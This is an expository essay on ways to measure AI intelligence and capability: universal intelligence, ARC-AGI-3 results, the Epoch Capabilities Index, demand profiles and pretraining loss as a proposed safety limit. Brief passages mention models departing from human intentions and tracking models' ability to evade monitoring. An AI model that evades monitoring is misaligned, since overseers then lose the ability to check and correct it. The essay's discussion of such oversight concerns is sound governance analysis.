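The same weights make the score almost insensitive to performance in the environments where people use AI. If the shortest description of a bank's payment system took a million bits, an agent that failed there completely would lose at most 2^(−1,000,000) of a point. A defender of the measure could plausibly reply that an agent able to learn in thousands of simple environments will probably learn in complicated ones too, but this is a prediction about agents that does not follow from the formula.

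Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute and noted that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Any such test has to use a particular programming language, and the choice matters a great deal.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

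Suppose two agents, Cedar and Elm, earn rewards by pressing one of two buttons. Cedar quickly settles on whichever button has given rewards so far. Elm experiments for longer, so it misses some early rewards, but this lets it discover more complicated patterns. There are only three environments and two programming languages for describing them.

| Invented environment | Cedar's reward | Elm's reward | Weight in language 1 | Weight in language 2 |
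|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same button always pays | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
| The paying button alternates | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| A pattern of lights shows which button pays | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **Cedar 0.5625, Elm 0.525** | **Cedar 0.2625, Elm 0.525** |

In language 1, Cedar scores 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.0125 = 0.5625 and beats Elm. Language 2 happens to have a built-in command for the game with the lights, which makes that environment the simplest of the three. In language 2, Elm scores twice as high as Cedar, although neither agent has changed.

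Legg and Hutter observe that K hardly depends on the language, because a fixed translator program can convert any program from one language to another. Switching languages therefore adds at most the length of the translator. An extra 20 bits are trivial in a description a million bits long, but they can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, because the weight has K in its exponent.

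Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how extreme this can be. Hutter had helped create the measure eight years earlier. He and Leike used a slightly different version, in which later rewards count for less, and called their results "entirely negative".

Their method is easiest to see with an agent that does nothing. An environment can behave normally as long as the agent does nothing, but give zero reward forever once it does anything else. If the reference machine is chosen so that this environment has a very short program, the environment carries so much weight that doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable score. The same method works for any policy that a computer can carry out.

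Leike and Hutter also show how the best agent can score close to zero. AIXI is a theoretical agent, too computationally demanding to run on any real computer, that has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They describe an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the same as AIXI's, and full reward forever otherwise. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They state the result for AIXI, but the construction uses only its first action, so it would work against any agent whose first action is predictable.

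A lookup table that lists AIXI's actions for enough steps would score almost as well as AIXI, because the rewards after the table runs out count for very little. The table would be impossibly large for any interesting number of steps, but it shows that even a test across all environments does not necessarily distinguish learning from memorisation.

Contrived machines are hard to ban because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one, though Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. An evaluator could accept only machines that need short translators to and from a standard machine, but would then have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. These are worst-case results. Evaluators who used two ordinary programming languages might well agree about most agents,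 but no theorem guarantees it, so they would have to check.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

Giving every problem the same weight, which may look more neutral than favouring simple ones, is possible when the set of problems is finite. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), by the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready, considers algorithms that look for good values of an unknown function by trying one input after another. It shows that all such algorithms perform equally well on average if there are finitely many inputs and values, every possible function is equally likely, and only the values an algorithm finds at new inputs affect its performance.

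For example, if each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens box 1 and finds a prize, which leaves four arrangements. Box 2 contains a prize in two of them, and so does box 3. Finding the first prize therefore doesn't help her decide where to look next, and no strategy can do better than choosing at random.

The argument that general intelligence is impossible, because an agent's gains on some problems must be offset by losses on others, would hold only if the world were like a random draw from all possible functions. Almost all of those functions have no pattern. For example, fewer than one in a thousand long binary sequences can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. In such a world, neither people nor machines could learn anything useful from experience.

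Even a little structure in the problems lets some search strategies outperform others. If exactly two boxes contain prizes and they are neighbours, a searcher who finds one in box 1 knows that the other is in box 2. A strategy that uses this rule beats random search, and it would work equally well for oil or software faults that cluster in the same way. The no-free-lunch theorems do not determine how much structure law, chemistry and programming share, which is an empirical question. They show that one agent can be better than another in general only relative to some assumption about which problems are likely.

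Universal intelligence treats simple environments as more likely, an assumption not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them by simplicity. The objection has some force. Each additional bit of description halves an environment's weight, and that exact rate does not follow from the world having patterns, which is hard to deny.

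### Separating generality from capability

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues dropped the requirement that an agent succeed in every environment. An agent with limited resources is bound to fail at some level of difficulty, so they measured how completely it succeeds below that level.

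Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty with ten tasks at each. One agent solves every task up to level 5 and none above it. Another solves half of the tasks at every level. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define capability as the area under the curve of success against difficulty, so the two agents are equally capable, with 50 tasks solved each. The first agent is more general because it solves every task up to its limit. The second resembles a chess engine, which in a mixed test would solve very hard chess problems but fail easy problems of other kinds.

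Unlike the formula of Dhar and colleagues, this measure does not lower a model's score for also solving harder tasks. A model that solves everything up to level 10 is as general as one that solves everything only up to level 1, and it is more capable.

An evaluator still has to put all the tasks on one scale of difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a friend's face is the other way round. On a scale based on human performance, a machine may appear to have gaps only because different tasks are hard for it. The same machine could have a different generality on a scale based on something else, such as the number of steps in the shortest solution.

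### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, objected to measuring performance alone. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a developer can buy a high level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, without producing a system that can cope with anything new. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a given scope of tasks. Leaving out some weights, the definition is:

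> Intelligence = the average, over tasks in the scope, of generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Prior knowledge is what the system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems learn to play a new card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the first more highly unless its designers had built in a strategy for that game.

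Chollet holds that intelligence always has a scope, and that a general AI should therefore be compared with people and start from similar knowledge. Otherwise the comparison would be unfair to one or the other, as it would be between a program with the rules of a card game built in and a person who has never seen a playing card. Tests in this tradition rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and can be counted, and they avoid language and learned facts.

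The definition is thus openly relative to human beings, which Legg and Hutter tried to avoid. It also shares some of their problem with reference machines, because Chollet uses program lengths to define difficulty, knowledge and experience. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) uses an imagined dialogue to express doubt that efficient learning, though one manifestation of intelligence, covers everything people mean by the word.

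### Scores on the ARC tests

The first two versions of ARC-AGI, the series of tests based on Chollet's ideas, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet (2026) introduced a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in which the test-taker plays unfamiliar games without instructions. At each step, the test-taker receives a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

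The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline, and 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation behind the tests set that baseline by recruiting about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Because people who gave up do not count towards the median, the baseline is more demanding than the performance of a typical participant.

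When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter scaffold. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

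Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as they stood in early December:

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest in the standard scaffold, at 81.2%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini is over 20 points in that scaffold but only 2.5 points with the adapters, partly because neither model can score above 100%.

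A test meant to measure something as general as learning efficiency is therefore very sensitive to how a model keeps its memories. OpenAI had already pointed this out in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The better set-up also cost less. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with it for about $19,000, compared with 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard one. ARC Prize now reports both results. The standard result compares models through the same interface, and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

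Smaller systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on a public competition leaderboard while running for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. Frieder attributes the result to many design, computation and training choices, none of which was decisive alone.

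ARC Prize had expected that AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. Instead, GPT-6 Astra, using the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience of a game.

The score is weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because it counts only actions within the games, while his formula also counts the prior knowledge and experience a system brings to them. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The designers try to address this by making the games so novel that earlier training offers little specific help. But developers can practise on the public games, and a model could become good at this style of game without memorising any particular one. *Definitional alignment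 before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same concern about Chollet's whole approach, that it may measure an aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

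### The assumptions that remain

Each definition replaces a named environment with a broader assumption about which environments matter.

| Approach | What it assumes about the world |
|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | A program could describe every environment, a single number can express success, and environments matter more if they are simple in the chosen language |
| Equal weight for all functions | What an agent has seen gives no clue to what it will see next |
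| Hernández-Orallo's generality | One scale can order very different tasks by difficulty |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | The tasks that matter are those within human scope, and people's starting knowledge is the right one for a comparison |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Short games with fixed rules are a fair sample of those tasks |

Leike and Hutter proved that if all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. An evaluator therefore cannot use this criterion to rank agents without weighting the environments. Whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's.

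Such rankings become possible once the evaluator limits the environments. In the example with the buttons, an agent that earned 0.95, 0.7 and 0.65 would beat both Cedar and Elm whatever the weights, and so in any programming language. A buyer could rely on that ranking without knowing which of the three environments the agent would face, but would need some reason to think it would face one of them.

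## Putting models on a single scale with pooled benchmarks or text prediction

Few models beat their rivals on every test, and many pairs of models have never taken the same test. A single benchmark also distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart.

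Researchers who want one scale for all models have tried pooling many benchmarks, rating the demands of individual questions, and measuring how well models predict text.

### How pooled benchmarks produce one number

Ho and colleagues adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Their formula is:

> expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

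Each model has one number for its capability, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty and one for its slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. It gives 27% when x is −1, 50% when x is 0, 73% when x is 1 and 88% when x is 2. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, x is 0, so the model scores about 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

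A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This can put two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

| Invented results | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Fir | 50% | not tested |
| Hazel | 88% | 27% |
| Oak | not tested | 73% |

Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Hazel's 88% on A puts it 20 points above A's difficulty, because 0.1 × 20 = 2 and σ(2) is 88%. Its 27% on B puts it 10 points below B's difficulty, so B is 30 points harder than A. Fir is level with A's difficulty. Oak is 10 points above B's difficulty, so it is 40 points above Fir.

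The evaluator has to choose the scale's zero and unit, because adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every gap while halving the slopes. For example, setting Hazel at 130 and Oak at 150 puts Fir and A at 110 and B at 140. The formula can then fill in the empty cells, predicting that Oak would score 98% on A and Fir about 5% on B.

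Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit of their scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the method as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of numbers is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

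The links matter much more. In the example, Fir and Oak can be compared only through Hazel. If Hazel's developer had trained it on questions like those in B, raising its score there to 50%, B would appear only 20 points harder than A. The estimated gap between Oak and Fir would shrink from 40 points to 30, although neither model had changed.

Real data contain many links, so one inflated score does less harm. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models still scored close to zero.

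### What the Epoch index predicts

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174 on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

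Small differences between scores mean little. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1, but their 90% intervals overlap (153.7 to 159.7 and 153.0 to 157.2). A model's score can also change after its release. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 in that list but 154.0 in Epoch AI's analysis of the speed of progress. The method fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others.

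Ho and colleagues assume that each model has a single level of capability. They say this is false, but they wanted to find out whether the simplest version would be useful. Their predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and about 71% on those with more than 25. Their capability estimates also predicted models' time horizons (the length of task each can complete) better than most single benchmarks did. These results support the earlier suggestion that a few numbers might summarise performance on many tasks.

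As long as slopes are positive, the formula predicts that a more capable model will beat a less capable one on every benchmark. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills.

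The formula fits people even less well. Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, and one number cannot produce both orderings.

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

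Pooled scores still depend on how the original tests were set up. Ho and colleagues used consistent set-ups for the tests that Epoch AI ran itself, but many outside results came from different scaffolds for different models. Their formula has no term for the scaffold, so if one developer used a better scaffold than its rivals, the method would attribute the improvement to the model. Developers may also publish only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to reduce this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent tests.

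The index therefore depends less on any one environment than a single benchmark does, but it still measures performance under the conditions that benchmark designers and testers happen to use.

### Whether capability has a natural unit

Nobody has found a unit of capability that represents the same amount at every level, as a centimetre does for height. Critics of capability scales object that the size of each interval depends on the statistical model and the choice of benchmarks, so a graph of rising capability has no natural scale for its vertical axis.

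Epoch AI describes its scale as linear and says that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, each 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but that factor differs between benchmarks. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Ten points therefore multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. The same improvement from 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

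The shape of the curve is also a choice. Fir, Hazel and Oak scored 110, 130 and 150, but an evaluator could relabel Hazel as 120 and reshape the curves to match. Oak's lead over Hazel would then be three times Hazel's lead over Fir, instead of equal to it. Every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, so no benchmark result could show which labels were right.

Time horizons are measured in familiar units, but Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

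These scales can still be useful if the intervals between scores have no meaning. Relabelling the scale changes neither the order of the models nor their predicted scores. A buyer who wants to know whether a model is likely to pass a particular benchmark can look up the score that Epoch AI associates with the model's place on the index, without deciding whether the model is "10% more capable" than another.

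Some claims about the speed of progress also hold after a smooth relabelling of the scale. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. If that change was abrupt, the relabelling could not remove it, because stretching the scale at that point would stretch the slopes just before and just after it equally. It could remove a gradual acceleration, however, and with only a few record-setting models each year, researchers cannot always tell which kind of change occurred.

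Breaking the record down by company can also change how we interpret it. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 speed-up in progress occurred in OpenAI's models, while progress in Anthropic's sped up in late 2025. On that account, the two apparent industry-wide accelerations may be one improvement in training that reached each company at a different time.

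The ranking of models is less reliable when evaluators change the benchmarks, as Alder and Birch showed. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes Anthropic's own index, sometimes called AECI, as Epoch AI's method with additional internal benchmarks. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The page says the links between the internal and public data are too sparse for scores on the two indices to be directly comparable. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. A company that wants a coding agent might reasonably prefer Anthropic's mix, but nobody outside Anthropic can recompute the scores.

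### Rating the demands of each question

In item response theory, a benchmark is difficult if the models tested on it tended to fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes an alternative that starts by rating the questions, using 18 rubrics. Each rubric is a written guide for judging how much of a particular ability or kind of knowledge a question requires. Researchers can then compare these ratings with a model's results to infer its level of each ability.

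*Scales++* (2025), which applies this approach to choosing small sets of test questions, uses 16 dimensions, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, knowledge of the natural sciences and awareness of what one does not know. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on every dimension, following the rubrics.

Suppose a question asks for the tax due under a long contract and is rated 3 for verbal comprehension, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 4 for applied knowledge. A model that usually handles levels 4, 3 and 2 on those dimensions will probably fail. Its profile shows that it can read the contract and do the arithmetic but does not know enough about tax. A pooled index might correctly predict that the model would get 60% of such questions right, but it would give no reason to expect failure on this one.

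This difference between predicting averages and predicting individual answers is central to the case for demand profiles. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark, the simplest prediction is that it has an 80% chance on every question. That prediction is right on average but does not help a user decide which questions to trust the model with. *General Scales* reports that traditional performance-based evaluation has had limited success in predicting results on individual questions. Its method trains a separate predictor, called an assessor, on each question's demand levels and on how hard the question is to guess. The assessor predicted results well on questions it had not seen, including those from new tasks and benchmarks.

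The predictor's success on new benchmarks matters more than its success on new questions from a familiar benchmark, which can come from learning that benchmark's quirks. Those quirks should help less on other benchmarks, so the result supports the context-free position, at least for tasks whose demands the rubrics can describe.

Demand ratings have another advantage over the pooled index, because they do not depend on which models are tested. Adding new models would not change an old question's ratings. However, the rubrics and the rater affect the ratings. If GPT-4o misses the step that makes a question hard, the profile will give a misleading explanation of why models fail it. A different rater could also give different ratings.

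The levels have no natural unit. The step from 1 to 2 in logical reasoning need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5, or as any step in verbal comprehension. An assessor can still learn from experience how each level affects success.

Demand profiles also provide little information about agents so far. An agent that repairs software may fail because it loses track of its notes at the fortieth step, and a rating of the original request would hardly reveal this.

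### Pretraining loss as a shared yardstick

Pretraining loss can be measured without giving a model any tasks. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, and the loss measures how well it does so. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to teach this base model to solve problems, write programs and act as an assistant. The loss doesn't measure the skills gained in this later training.

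*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate perplexity. For each token in a test text, the evaluator looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next, takes its negative natural logarithm (the loss), and averages the losses. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, the losses would be 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average would be 1.07. Perplexity is e raised to that average, or about 2.9 here, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

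On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text and use this measure to inform shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques for building AI systems draw on intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression is equivalent to prediction because a program that better predicts what comes next can store text in fewer bits. A loss of 0.99 nats per token corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10.

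Pachocki published results for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. On a typical step, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 assigned it about 47%.

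Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to train better models, with lower loss, using the same amount of computation. An employee of the evaluation organisation METR who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

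METR found that pretraining loss in OpenAI's figures had begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

The acceleration does not necessarily mean that research became seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated improvements at once. This explanation fits OpenAI president Greg Brockman's description of a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. It also fits the observation in *Don't Worry About the Vase* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between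 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of test code is small.

Loss can be measured in bits, which mean the same thing everywhere, but people care about bits only if they know what abilities come with them. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Equal falls in loss may also differ in importance, because some of the text, such as an arbitrary choice of variable name, is unpredictable to any model. If that kept the loss from going below 0.6, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a third of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of what remained.

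### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve and explained why loss would be a poor limit by itself. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection is that it does not register improvements from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists these figures:

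| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit only on how low a model's loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost equal losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

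The estimates that Ho and colleagues published a year earlier show the same order, with GPT-4o at 1.77 on their scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. This suggests that Anthropic's private benchmarks did not produce the pattern. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 a year, so the step from GPT-4o to o3 represents about 16 months of progress, nearly all of which a limit based only on loss would have missed.

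Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned almost two years earlier that laws tied to the scale of pretraining could miss gains from reasoning during use. He also cited growing evidence that progress in pretraining might be stalling. OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 is consistent with that, but the fall in loss since early 2026 shows that pretraining can still improve rapidly. His point about reasoning still holds, because the loss calculation doesn't let a model reason before it predicts each token.

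Kaplan's comparison shows that loss cannot be the only measure, but Pachocki had proposed using it alongside other measurements. Used that way, loss could still be an early warning, because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and a stronger base model gives later training more to build on.

The two kinds of measure have recently diverged in the opposite direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss has broken its earlier trend while the ECI and another index, MCI, have not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Benchmarks usually let a model write at length before it answers, so a model that uses the extra tokens well can score higher without improving its loss.

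Kaplan also expects that a limit on loss would give developers an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train.

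These predictions about how companies would respond depend on what else the agreement limited. A rule that also covered capability after all training would give companies less reason to shift effort from one stage to the other. Kaplan proposes tracking that capability together with models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Tokenizers, private code and gaming

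A model's average loss per token depends on how its tokenizer divides the text. Suppose two models compress a file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other splits it into 800, the average losses are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and the first OpenAI models to get below 0.8. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) makes dependence on tokenizers and vocabularies one of its main objections to limits based on loss.

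Evaluators can largely correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. This matters even among OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions a concern that the published figures do not account for the change. Larger vocabularies usually produce fewer tokens, so the uncorrected figures would understate the progress between the two models.

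The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's caution that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because the data and units differ. Models are less likely to have seen private code during training, but outsiders cannot check the results, and publishing the code would let developers train on it.

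Testing every model on the same public text would not make the comparison fair either. A model trained mostly on programs will predict programs better than one trained mostly on novels, whatever their general abilities. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they trained small models on public datasets from different years. They could not use loss on a fixed text to compare models whose training data differed, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results. They found that improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models. If larger models behave similarly, much of the progress that a common scale should measure comes from changes in training data, which also make losses hard to compare.

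An average over all tokens also gives no extra weight to the important ones. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token program determines whether the program works. If a model raises its probability for the correct token from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only about 0.002.

Using loss as a limit would also reverse developers' usual incentive to inflate benchmark scores, since those approaching the limit would want their loss to look worse. Kaplan argues that they could do this easily, and without weakening the final model, by changing the training arrangements or the format of the evaluation. For example, a developer could hold back some code from pretraining and add it after measuring the loss. Outside auditors would need to see the whole training process, not just published loss figures, to detect this.

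### Which changes each scale can detect

The three approaches respond differently when developers change a model or evaluators change their tests.

| Change | Pooled index | Demand profile | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Rises if the benchmarks test the new skills | Rises if the rated questions test them | Does not change |
| A better scaffold | Rises if evaluators use it in the tests | Rises if evaluators use it in the tests | Does not change |
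| Results from new models | Can shift older models' scores | Leaves the demand ratings unchanged | Does not change |
| A different test text | Does not change | Does not change | Can change a great deal |
| A tool that no test included | Does not change | Does not change | Does not change |

Loss depends least on tools and institutions, but this is because it excludes the later training and the tools that make a model useful. The pooled index includes more of what people care about, but also more of the circumstances of the tests. Demand profiles help most with a new task, if someone can describe the task's demands in advance.

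The last row of the table matters most to organisations that build their own systems. O'Shei points out that perplexity cannot be used to predict what an agent will do with an API key, a credential that lets a program use another service. A high place on the Epoch index cannot be used for this either if none of the benchmarks involved that service. These organisations can still use any of the three scales to choose which models to try first.

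## Designing an evaluation for a particular deployment

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that drafts discharge letters and has shortlisted three models from public scores. It still does not know whether any of them would work on its wards. When a patient goes home, a hospital doctor writes this letter to tell the patient's family doctor about the diagnosis, treatment, any medication changes and necessary follow-up. If the letter gives the wrong dose, the next prescription may repeat it.

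Designing an evaluation for this hospital takes seven steps. The evaluator names the decision, specifies the setting, chooses measures of what matters there, samples tasks from the real work, sets the budget and elicitation, chooses a comparator, and reports the evaluation's limits. The hospital and its figures are invented.

### The decision and the setting

The hospital's medical director has to decide whether to extend the assistant from one trial ward to all six medical wards. She will do so if it saves doctors at least five minutes a letter and the letters they sign contain no more serious medication errors than before. The evaluator therefore knows which errors to count and how large a time saving matters, and would have to guess at both if asked only "How good is the assistant?"

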